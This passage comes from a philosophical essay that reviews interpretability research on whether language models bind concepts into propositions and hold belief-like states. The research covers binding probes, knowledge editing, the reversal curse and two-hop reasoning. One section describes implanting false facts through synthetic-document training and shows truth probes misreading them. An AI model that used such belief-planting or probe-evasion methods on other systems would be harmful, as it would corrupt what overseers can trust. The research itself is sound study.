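g(Peru) + c₂ − d = g(Peru) + c₁

Italy now has Laura's marker and Peru has Greg's. If the proposal is right, the model should answer as if Greg lived in Peru, even though the prompt is unchanged.

With no markers swapped, LLaMA-30B, a model with about 30 billion parameters, gave the right answer at least 99 per cent of the time. After Feng and Steinhardt swapped the countries' markers, it gave the original answer at most 3 per cent of the time, and swapping the names' markers had the same effect. Swapping both restored the original pairs, and accuracy returned to at least 97 per cent. Using random vectors of the same length instead had almost no effect.

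This intervention gives better evidence of composition than pushing activations along a truth direction, because it changes which concepts are paired without changing the concepts themselves. Greg can be paired with Peru because the model's state for Peru is not tied to Laura.

The experiments also bear on Davies's distinction between a mind with one shared rule for predication and a mind with a separate copy for each predicate. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the markers in texts about three people with markers from other tasks. Accuracy was 80 per cent with markers from a task about fruit and 71 per cent with markers from a task about coloured shapes, compared with 88 per cent for markers from the same task and 33 per cent for guessing. A marker that joins a shape to its colour can therefore largely replace one that joins a person to a city, which favours a shared rule. But the sharing has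 limits. Accuracy was only 47 per cent with markers from a task with longer attributes, and Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

### Propositional probes

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Belinda Li and colleagues had already trained probes for propositions about the small world that a text describes. Chalmers gives the example of a probe that detects whether a key is in a chest, and he objects that such probes make no special use of a proposition's structure. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt avoid this objection in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024) by decoding the parts of a proposition separately and then joining them.

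The method uses four linear probes, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods. Each probe is applied to the activations at every token and outputs either a value, such as "Italy", or nothing. For each country, occupation or food, the method then finds the name whose activations carry the most similar marker. If the best match for "Italy" is "Greg", it outputs the proposition that Greg lives in Italy.

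The difficult step was finding the part of activation space that contains the markers. Feng and colleagues first moved the two pairs' markers to their midpoint, after which the model's answers about who lived where were no better than guesses. They then looked for pairs of small changes, one to a name's activations and one to a country's, that together restored the right answer. The directions with the strongest effect form the binding subspace, which they limited to 50 of the model's 5,120 dimensions. They identified these directions by their effect on the model's answers, so the model evidently uses them.

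The model was Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each passage gave six facts about two people. Feng and colleagues built the probes using simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories that GPT-3.5 had written from the same kinds of facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they also questioned the model directly. The table gives the share of passages for which each method got all six propositions right. It also gives the overlap, which is the number of propositions in both the decoded and correct sets divided by the number in either.

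| Passage | Questions: all six right | Questions: overlap | Probes: all six right | Probes: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 100% | 1.00 | 97% | 0.99 |
| Stories | 93% | 0.98 | 55% | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 40% | 0.78 | 26% | 0.78 |
| Template sentences after "Always answer the opposite." | 7% | 0.49 | 98% | 0.99 |
| Stories after the same instruction | 4% | 0.48 | 55% | 0.90 |
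| Spanish stories after the same instruction | 6% | 0.51 | 24% | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0% | 0.00 | 9% | 0.68 |

One control illustrates Chalmers's point about concept logs, since an almost perfect log contained no usable information about who lived where. On the template sentences, each of the four probes found the right set of values at least 99 per cent of the time. But when Feng and colleagues replaced the binding subspace with a random one, the method never got all six propositions right, and the overlap fell to 0.33. Attaching three of the six attributes to the wrong person would give the same score, because three propositions would then be in both sets and nine in at least one.

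The instruction to answer the opposite made the model's answers much less accurate but barely changed the decoded propositions. Feng and colleagues conclude that models often represent a text faithfully even when they answer unfaithfully. We would expect this result if the content of a proposition were separate from the model's attitude toward it. However, the probes don't show what that attitude is. A model that only registered what the passage said, as a reader does with a novel, would produce the same results as one that accepted it.

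The decoded propositions were not always faithful to the text. Feng and colleagues wrote texts that gave the sex of people in stereotypically male and female occupations. The model's answers leaned towards the stereotype, and so did the decoded bindings, though to a lesser extent. Prior associations can therefore influence which concepts a model binds together, as well as how it answers questions about them.

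The method never decodes the predicate, which is its biggest weakness. It infers "lives in" from the fact that Italy is a country, which works because countries appear in these passages only as places where people live. Given "Greg hates Italy", it could still report that Greg lives there. It also cannot represent "not", so given "Greg does not live in Italy", it could only report that he does or report nothing. Feng and colleagues also found the binding measure too noisy to reliably tell the second person from the third in a text about three people.

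### Several ways to find a bound item

Most early work on binding used texts with only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to twenty pairs and found that models retrieve the answer in three ways. Suppose the text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and the question is what Tim loves. A model can retrieve "tea" by its position in the fourth clause (the positional mechanism), by its pairing with "Tim" (the lexical mechanism), or through a pointer to the word "tea" itself (the reflexive mechanism).

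To tell these apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on a second text in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked what Ann loves. They then copied the last token's activations from this run into the first run. If the copied signal encoded "the second clause", the model should answer "jam". If it encoded "whatever goes with Ann", the model should answer "ale", and if it was a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie".

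All three effects occurred. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of a list of twenty, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many other answers came from clauses near the right one. A formula that combined the three mechanisms matched the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Position alone scored 0.44, lower than treating every answer as equally likely (0.50). Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar mixture in nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters.

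The marker could record the order in which the pairs first appeared, and then stay attached to a word's activations when researchers move them to another position in the text. This would be compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that such moves hardly change a model's answers. Feng and colleagues found that their binding subspace partly reflects order.

A model can use a mixture of mechanisms and still satisfy the generality constraint, as long as it uses the same mixture for every subject. The errors in the middle of a long list depend on a pair's position rather than its subject matter. They are more like the errors of people, who also tend to remember the first and last items on a list best, than the failures of Carruthers's bee, which can't combine two kinds of spatial representation at all.

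In a transformer of this kind, a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the activations for "Tim" can't include anything about "tea". This makes the lexical mechanism unavailable for "Who loves tea?", and the model has to rely more on the reflexive one. This asymmetry is more worrying because a model could in principle be good at finding what someone loves and bad at finding who loves it, although both questions concern the same proposition.

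### Lookbacks and the holder of a belief

A prompt can also say or imply what a character believes, and the model must then track whose belief it is as well as its content. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave models stories in which, for example, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, then asked what one of the characters believed a container held. Their main results are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and they report similar results for a larger Llama model and a smaller Qwen model.

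Prakash and colleagues found that the model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It copies the labels for Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", where they serve as an address. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their labels to find the matching address and retrieves the label of the drink, "second". It then uses that label to find the word "coffee". They call each of these steps a lookback, because the model stores information at an earlier token and retrieves it only when a question requires it.

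An experiment by Prakash and colleagues provides evidence for two separate steps. They used a second story in which the characters and containers appear in the opposite order and the drinks are new, so the right answer is the first drink, tea. They then copied the activations at the last token from this story into the original one. When they did so after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 tests, so the activations there already contained the word. When they did so between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but the right answer in neither. The activations copied at these layers evidently contained the label "first", which the model then used to look up the drink in the original story.

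On this account, the model stores the content of a belief under an address that includes the believer. If the story does not say that Carla can see what Bob does, the right answer to a question about what Carla believes is in Bob's jar is "unknown". If the story adds that Carla can observe Bob's actions, the model performs a further lookback to retrieve information about Bob when answering the question about Carla. Carla now also counts as knowing that the jar contains beer, so the model can keep the content of a belief the same while changing who holds it.

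Either person can fill either role in the observing relation, as with rock and scissors, so a model has to treat "Bob can observe Carla's actions" differently from "Carla can observe Bob's actions". Because there were only two characters, Prakash and colleagues could not establish exactly what this third lookback retrieves, so it is unclear how the model marks who is observing whom.

Stories of this form are also limited because nobody in them has a false belief. Each character either knows what a container holds or has no idea. The model can therefore answer "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" from the same record it would use for "What does the cup contain?", without needing a separate way to represent beliefs.

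### A shared slot for belief and reality

False beliefs remove that shortcut. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red," and asked either what Anna thinks or what is true. To find small subspaces that controlled the answer, they swapped part of the activations between two prompts and kept the directions for which the swap worked best.

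Steele and colleagues call one such subspace, which holds the colour, the value slot. They trained it on questions about belief, so that importing its contents from another prompt changed the model's answer to the colour in that other prompt. Importing the contents of the same subspace also changed the answers to questions about reality. On average, a slot trained on one kind of question kept between 87 and 95 per cent of its effect on the other kind in the three main models, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B.

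A second subspace, at the end of the question, determines which colour the model retrieves. Steele and colleagues call it a router. To test it, they replaced its contents with those from a prompt that stated a belief about a different object in a different colour. A model that had been about to answer "red" now answered "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup to be. This happened in all 90 test items for each model, and the other prompt's colour never appeared in the answer. A separate router did the same for reality, and using the wrong router had at most 28 per cent of the effect. When Steele and colleagues removed the belief router from OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on questions about Anna's belief fell from 96 per cent to zero, whereas removing a random subspace made almost no difference.

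These results separate content from attitude more directly than the work on lookbacks does. The same slot can hold either the colour Anna believes ("blue") or the real colour ("red"), and a different part of the activations determines which of them the question is about. The results also show that relying on a probe alone can lead researchers to look for this distinction in the wrong place. In one Qwen model, a linear probe on the activations at the colour word could be used to identify perfectly whether the colour came from the clause about belief or the one about reality, but the subspace at that word that controlled the answer did not distinguish them.

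But the slot holds only a colour, not the whole proposition that the cup is blue. The belief is also Anna's rather than the model's, and even the reality router only leads the model to repeat what the prompt describes as real. Steele and colleagues therefore take no position on whether the states they found meet philosophers' standards for belief.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, extended the experiment to other contexts in which a text departs from reality, such as paintings, the past and hypothetical situations. A router trained on one type of context also controlled the others, with transfer scores between 0.71 and 0.89 across three families of small models. These models therefore seem to handle "Anna believes the cup is blue" much like "In the painting, the cup is blue".

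The common test of swapping colours between contexts doesn't check for a feature that philosophers regard as distinctive of belief. If the man in the hat is Anna's neighbour, a painting of the man in the hat is also a painting of her neighbour. But Anna can believe that the man in the hat is a spy without believing that her neighbour is one.

### Binding and truth

All of these experiments concern information given in the prompt, whereas most truth probes concern facts that a model learned in training. Feng and Steinhardt emphasise this difference. A model has to represent an invented pairing in its activations, because its weights contain nothing about that pairing, but it can recall from its weights that Paris is in France, possibly without any markers of the kind they found. Good evidence that a model can bind Greg to Italy is therefore only indirect evidence about how it represents familiar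 facts.

The range of propositions is also narrow. Most of the texts are short and use a few fixed relations, and the things that fill one role can rarely fill the other. If a text links a person to the country they live in, for example, only the person can be the resident. A marker that paired things up without recording their roles would be enough for these tasks, but not for distinguishing "Mary loves John" from "John loves Mary".

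Propositions are harder still to decode from texts in which things change. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used stories about objects in numbered boxes and trained a separate probe for each of 100 objects. In Llama-3.1-70B, the probes could not recover a consistent record of the overall state of the boxes from the activations at the final token. The model may instead work out the contents of a particular box when it is asked about that box, which would fit the evidence for lookbacks. This is compatible with Evans's constraint, which does not require a thinker to keep an assembled copy of each thought, but it means that a complete log of propositions may be impossible to read from any single point in the text.

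Chalmers suggests combining sparse autoencoders with binding probes, so that researchers could log propositions made from a much wider range of concepts. This still would not show whether the model takes those propositions to be true. Steele and colleagues come closer to connecting binding with truth by describing their reality readout as adjacent to truth directions. But they treat reality as one of the frames that a router can select, and they do not test whether the readout and the truth directions are the same signal.

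Researchers could test whether a truth probe's score depends on how the model has bound the concepts. They would put "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru" in a prompt, add the statement "Greg lives in Italy", and apply the probe at the end of that statement. They would then swap the two countries' markers in the first part of the prompt. If the score depends on binding, it should fall for "Greg lives in Italy" and rise for "Greg lives in Peru", even though the words haven't changed. If the scores don't change but the model's answers about Greg and Laura do, the probe is detecting something other than the truth of the bound proposition.

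## Changing one fact or one concept and tracing the consequences

Swapping binding markers changes what a model takes from a prompt, but most of what a model can state about Paris comes from its training. If that knowledge includes beliefs, they are dispositional in Chalmers's sense and lie in the weights. Researchers can change the weights, or the activations the weights produce, and see which other answers change along with the targeted one. These experiments come closest to the test of revision that Davies added to Evans's evidence from learning and loss.

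It matters whether researchers change a concept or a fact. In Evans's language of one hundred sentences, ten thoughts change together if "John" comes to name someone else. But if a speaker learns only that John is no longer bald, one sentence goes from true to false, whether the speaker treats the sentences as a list or as structured. Changing a single fact can distinguish the two speakers only if the language has other names for John, other ways of saying that he is bald, or inferences from one sentence to another. English has all of these. For example, someone who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would expect its visitors to hear Italian, and would stop directing tourists in Paris to it.

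### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves a fact. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the vectors for the subject's name, and then restored one internal state at a time to its noise-free value. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the last token of the name recovered as much as 8.7 points. Much of this effect came from the feed-forward networks in the middle layers. (A feed-forward network is the part of a layer that processes each token's vector separately.)

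Meng and colleagues then treated a weight matrix W in one of these networks as a memory that converts keys into values. The key is a vector that the model computes when it reaches the end of a name such as "Eiffel Tower", and the value carries what the model recalls about the tower. Their editing method, ROME, has three steps:

1. Find the tower's key, k*, by averaging over 50 short texts that end in its name.
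2. Search for a value, v*, that makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but hardly changes how it completes "The Eiffel Tower is a".
3. Change W so that the key k* produces v*.

The new matrix is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*),

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k* gives v*, as intended. For any other key k, the memory's output changes by

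W′k − Wk = m(v* − Wk*), where m = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The number m measures how similar k is to the tower's key. It is 1 for the tower's own key and should be close to 0 for an unrelated one, so the edit affects a statement only if the model computes a key similar to the tower's while processing that statement.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements. After the edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4 per cent of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer was more probable in 78.1 per cent of cases before the edit and 75.4 per cent after it. Ordinary further training on the new statement reduced this to 40.4 per cent. When ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine,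 but it did not start describing Robert Millikan, another physicist, as a doctor.

The edit therefore reaches well beyond one sentence, as we would expect if the model had a reusable state for Pierre Curie. But such edits have limits. The best-known ROME edit puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, after which the model writes that the tower is across from St Peter's Basilica. *But is it really in Rome?*, an investigation on the forum LessWrong that mostly used GPT-2, shows that the edit works only if the prompt contains the words "Eiffel Tower". The edited model talks about the Colosseum when given a prompt about Rome that doesn't name the tower, and it still puts the tower in Paris when given a prompt about Paris.

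Meng and colleagues acknowledged that their edits work in one direction. Changing the model's answers about the Space Needle does not change its answer when asked for Seattle's landmark, which requires a separate edit. This follows from the formula, because when a prompt mentions only Rome, the model has to answer before it has computed the tower's key, so m is small at every token and the edit has almost no effect.

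Some of this may result from the editing method. ROME edits one place in one layer, and the LessWrong investigation compares it to brain surgery, which could easily leave a person with inconsistent beliefs. A successful edit also doesn't show that the original fact was stored in the place that was edited. But the edit changed the answer in one direction and not in the other, so GPT-2 must have used at least partly separate weights for the two answers.

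*But is it really in Rome?* also describes edits that applied to a name rather than to the thing named. After an edit that made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the model answered English when the prompt named her, but still answered French when the prompt identified her by a film she had appeared in. Another edit changed the model's answer about where cheese comes from. It sometimes affected "cheddar", "feta" and "gouda", but had no effect on "fromage", the French word for cheese. If the edit had changed a concept of cheese, "fromage" should have changed too. The edit seems instead to have spread to words with similar keys, although the results varied with the prompt.

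### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested such consequences systematically in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They built a collection of several thousand edits, each with about 19 to 27 questions about facts that should change or stay the same. They scored only edits that worked, and only questions about facts the model already got right, so missing knowledge can't explain the failures. One of their edits falsely adds Nicholas Carminowe to the siblings of the musician Prince. The table gives GPT-2's accuracy after edits by three methods: ROME; MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once; and MEND, which uses a second network to compute the weight changes.

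| What should happen after an edit | Example | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that follow logically change | Prince is now a sibling of Nicholas | 26.5% | 29.0% | 39.1% |
| The edit combines with facts about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Nicholas's | 37.9% | 35.3% | 17.0% |
| The edit combines with facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records now include Nicholas | 37.7% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
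| Unrelated facts about the subject stay the same | Prince has the same mother | 37.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |

The edits did much better with other names for the same subject, with accuracy of at least 86.8 per cent for every model and method. This seems to show that they changed something more general than a response to one name, although the example Cohen and colleagues give, "Prince Roger Nelson", contains the original name and may therefore produce a similar key. Describing Prince as the founder of Paisley Park Records is a better test of whether an edit changed a concept of Prince, and the edits failed it most of the time.

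The last row of the table may seem surprising, since changing Prince's siblings should not affect his mother. *But is it really in Rome?* suggests an explanation. When the model reaches the end of a subject's name, it has not yet processed the words that specify which fact is needed, so it retrieves many facts about the subject together and selects from them later. ROME replaces the whole value, so it can damage facts about Prince that it was not meant to change. This is some evidence that GPT-2 organises facts by subject, but as in Davies's nutrient case, damage to many facts about one subject does not rule out a list.

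Edits to facts about popular subjects produced fewer of the correct logical consequences. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, accuracy on this test after ROME edits was 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen facts but 5.5 per cent for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because more facts depend on each fact about a popular subject. GPT-J may also have learned many of those dependent facts directly from its training data rather than inferring them, so that an edit to one doesn't change the others. It may therefore store its most familiar facts more like separate items in a list than it does obscure ones.

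Cohen and colleagues got their best results by leaving the weights unchanged and beginning the prompt with the new fact, introduced by the words "Imagine that". Averaged over the three sets of edits, this method beat ROME by more than 10 points with the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 points with the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. These models could therefore work out many of the consequences of a false statement when it was in the prompt. This matters because Evans's condition concerns which thoughts a thinker can entertain, and a prompt beginning "Imagine that" is an instruction to entertain one. ROME's failures mainly show that changing one stored association does not change everything the model would infer from it.

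### Implanted facts

A false statement about the Eiffel Tower leaves much of the imagined world undecided. If the tower is in Rome, did Paris ever have it? Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, avoided this problem by writing several paragraphs about a world in which each false fact was true, including its background and consequences. They compared three methods of implanting the facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct:

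- **Prompting:** They had another model write 20 persuasive prompts for each fact and used the most effective one.
- **Direct editing:** They divided the description into single claims and wrote these into the weights with AlphaEdit, a more recent editing method.
- **Synthetic documents:** They trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that took the fact for granted, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

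The 24 facts varied in plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, and others were false but believable claims about earlier events, such as a golfer rejecting a move to a rival league. Others were subtle technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The least plausible, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square, contradicted basic knowledge.

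Slocum and colleagues measured generality by giving the model tasks that an implanted claim should affect indirectly. One such claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate how much a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. Prompting and synthetic documents both led the model to use the false temperature in these tasks, but direct editing mostly failed to. The false law of gravity even affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

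The two successful methods produced different results when Slocum and colleagues challenged the model. They told it that it had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text containing the implanted fact, or had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact, while models trained on documents mostly kept it unless it was among the least plausible, and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, letting the model reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering made little difference.

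Prompting left the weights unchanged, and the model still used the false fact in tasks several steps removed from it. That is good evidence that Llama can combine an unfamiliar claim with concepts it already has. The evidence from synthetic documents is harder to interpret, because the descriptions used to generate them spelled out some of the consequences. If the documents did the same, training could have changed many separate entries, much like the search routine for "John". Slocum and colleagues found that training on varied documents generalised much better than training on paraphrases of the description, which fits this explanation. But documents about cakes seem unlikely to have covered everything from oven software to maintenance budgets.

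The model that learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. A person might likewise use a false law in a physics exercise about an imaginary universe and reject it elsewhere. Since the model could apply the law to new cases, a lack of recombinable concepts is not the most likely explanation. The failure has more to do with the model's inconsistent attitude to the law than with the structure of what it represented.

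Slocum and colleagues also trained truth probes on ordinary general knowledge. Whether the falsehoods were implanted by prompting or by training on documents, the probes classified most of them as true and the facts they replaced as false. The least plausible falsehoods were again the exception. Since prompted models often gave up the same claims under pressure, the probes must respond partly to what a model accepts in a particular context. A positive reading is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief.

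A stricter probe could often distinguish implanted falsehoods from true facts. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the other. The probes classified most implanted falsehoods as false, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. This doesn't show that the model disbelieves the implanted falsehoods. One probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and partly on features for how normal a text seems, and the synthetic documents contained an unusual number of words expressing surprise.

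*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to combine prompting with training on synthetic documents. Each training document takes a fact for granted and follows a prompt that states that fact. The resulting model accepted facts in the prompt more firmly than an ordinary prompted model, but it still abandoned them when someone argued with it over several turns. Models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact resisted such arguments better.

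### "A is B" and "B is A"

ROME edits work in only one direction, and so does much of what models learn in ordinary training. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", with 30 paraphrases of each. The largest model supplied the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time when the description had come first in training, and the description from the name 50 per cent of the time when the name had come first. When the order was reversed, accuracy was at most 0.1 per cent, and the right name was no more probable than a random one. Larger models, more data and examples of other facts in both orders did not help.

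Berglund and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This experiment is less conclusive because no one outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on. Its later training may also have made it less likely to answer questions about private individuals, although models without that later training showed the same pattern.

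The gap has narrowed but not disappeared. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5's recall rate was 82.9 per cent on questions in the usual direction and 74 per cent on reversed ones, though GPT-4 was tested on different questions. Twelve of the 13 models the paper compares did worse on reversed questions, and the exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

This may not breach the generality constraint, because "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne" describe the same fact. The second sentence does not rearrange the first into a new thought, as "John loves Mary" rearranges "Mary loves John". For other relations, a correct reversal also has to change the relation. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that exchanging the two terms does not always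 give a valid inverse. The reverse of "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is that her son is Tom Cruise, not that he is her mother.

A model can also entertain a thought that it fails to recall. Berglund and colleagues report that GPT-4 has no trouble inferring "B is A" when the prompt contains "A is B", though this ability may require a model of a certain size. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) uses prompts which state that one person is another's father or son, and has models complete a second sentence that reverses the relation. Small models tended to prefer the wrong name even though the prompt contained the answer, whereas Mistral-7B largely avoided this error. For models of that size and above, failing to recall "B is A" is therefore not by itself a breach of Evans's condition. The model has the concepts and can combine them, but has not connected the fact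 to one of the cues that should prompt its recall.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this diagnosis. It separates the effect of word order from a model's grasp of inverse relations, such as parent and child, and attributes the failure to word order. When the training data included facts in both orders, models did almost equally well in both directions.

The result still counts against saying that these models believe what they have learned. By Stich's standard, a belief is available for many kinds of inference, but the models could retrieve the fact about Uriah Hawthorne only when given his name first. People also recall some things better in one direction. For example, they find it easier to say which letter follows K than which precedes it. But they can usually work out the answer with some effort, whereas GPT-3 gave the right name no more probability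 than a random one.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* argues that models know facts in both directions, because reversed multiple-choice questions were no harder than direct ones. For nine of the 13 models, the reversed questions were easier. But multiple choice gives the model the cue it was missing. If "Tom Cruise" is one of the options, the model can recall his mother from his name and check whether she is the person in the question, which requires only the fact in its original direction. The result shows that the model can use the fact once both names are present, which is more than a one-way link would suggest, but it is not evidence of a single record that works both ways.

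Some training methods remove the reversal curse, for instance by hiding words anywhere in a sentence and having the model fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined how models trained this way succeed. The training worked only if the model learned to predict each name, and probes suggested that the models then stored the two directions as separate entries. They found little evidence of a single representation of the fact, independent of direction. A model can therefore answer correctly both ways and still store facts in something like a list. Its concepts might still be reusable, because two separate entries could each draw on the same state for Uriah Hawthorne.

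### Combining two facts learned separately

If entries do share concepts in this way, a model should be able to combine them in inferences, as people do with the two beliefs about death caps. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024; Owain Evans, not the philosopher) studied whether language models make such inferences. They taught four models (Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked which city Russ's spouse was born in.

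The models recalled the single facts perfectly. When they could write out their reasoning, they also answered most questions that combined two facts. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance, even though their training had included 450 other sets of facts with the combined question and its answer. The two models whose probabilities Balesni and colleagues could measure assigned the right city about the same probability as a randomly chosen one.

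Balesni and colleagues tested two possible explanations. A model runs its layers in order, so it has to retrieve Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. If the model stored facts in random layers, this order would be right about half the time, so accuracy should have been around 50 per cent. They nonetheless forced Llama to learn the facts about marriages in earlier layers and the facts about birthplaces in later ones, but it still couldn't combine them. Training the model to represent the spouse internally while it read the question didn't help either.

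They suggest instead that the state for Hay depends on the role Hay plays in a statement. From "Russ is married to Hay", the model learns a state that makes it produce the word "Hay". From "Hay was born in Showing", it learns to retrieve a city from the state it forms when it reads "Hay". If these states differ, retrieving Hay as an answer doesn't give the model the state it needs to look up her birthplace. Writing the name down solves the problem, because the model can then read it. If this hypothesis is right, the model has no single state for Hay that it uses in both statements, so it lacks concept-level structure for these invented people. That would be a more serious failure than the reversal curse, which could result from missing links between concepts the model does have.

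The failure depended heavily on how the model had learned the facts. Llama could answer some of the combined questions immediately when the two facts appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt among facts about ten other sets of people. Success after training on a single document is weaker evidence of composition, because the model could have connected Russ directly with Showing. The success with prompts rules out a general inability to combine two facts without writing out the reasoning.

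Balesni and colleagues also taught Llama invented facts about people's connections to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions that combined these with facts the model had already learned, such as who created Nadia's favourite language or when it was released. Llama recalled the new facts more than 99 per cent of the time and the old ones about 65 per cent of the time, and it answered about 20 per cent of the combined questions correctly without writing anything first. No text could have given it these answers directly, so it must have combined the two facts. If it had always combined the facts it could recall, its accuracy would have been roughly 65 per cent, so it missed most of the questions for which it could recall both facts.

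Each of the 17 sets of invented facts came with questions about only two to four properties, so this experiment shows that the model can use its state for something like Scala in a few different thoughts. That is fewer than the ten sentences about John in Evans's language, but the link to Nadia was new and the questions did not mention Scala by name. Balesni and colleagues do not know why a familiar thing in the middle makes the inference possible. One explanation is that Scala appears so often in text, as an answer and as a subject, that the model has learned a state that works in both roles.

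Success can also depend on what kind of thing connects the two facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) excludes questions that a model could guess, and still finds that models can combine facts they already know. But their success rate varied greatly with the type of connecting item, such as a country or a year, and much less when they wrote out their reasoning. Failures that depend on type are more like those of Carruthers's bee than like people's scattered lapses. Larger models may be better at answering immediately, as Balesni and colleagues found when they compared models on real facts, but they may also have memorised more of the answers.

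### Replacing Texas with California

A model's answers to questions don't show whether it reached them through the connecting concept. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues investigated this inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, by asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model can answer "Austin" by going from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The researchers found features for Texas in the model's activations, although the prompt did not mention Texas. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

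This experiment comes closer than ROME to testing the revision of a concept. A ROME edit changes what the model recalls about one subject, whereas this experiment leaves the weights and the facts stored in them unchanged and alters which U.S. state the model represents. The model then answers "Sacramento" by using the stored fact that Sacramento is the capital of California. The swap also differs from changing a word in the prompt, because the model had inferred the state from "Dallas".

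The swap, however, tests only whether the model uses its internal state for Texas to find a capital. The result would be the same if the original features simply meant "answer Austin" and the replacements meant "answer Sacramento". To show a more general concept of Texas, the same replacement would have to change the answers to other questions that depend on the state, such as which governor Dallas residents elect or which ocean is nearest to their state's coast, but not the answer to a question about the mayor of Dallas. Researchers have tested ROME edits on a wider range of questions, but on most kinds of consequence the edits failed more often than they succeeded.

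Lindsey and colleagues also found a route that bypasses Texas. Balesni and colleagues summarise the result as showing that Claude 3.5 Haiku has real circuits for two-step reasoning alongside shortcuts. A shortcut here would be a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Because the model can reach the same answer either way, a correct answer doesn't show which route produced it. When the question is about an invented person such as Nadia, the shortcut is unavailable and the model succeeds much less often.

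## Behavioural tests of recombination

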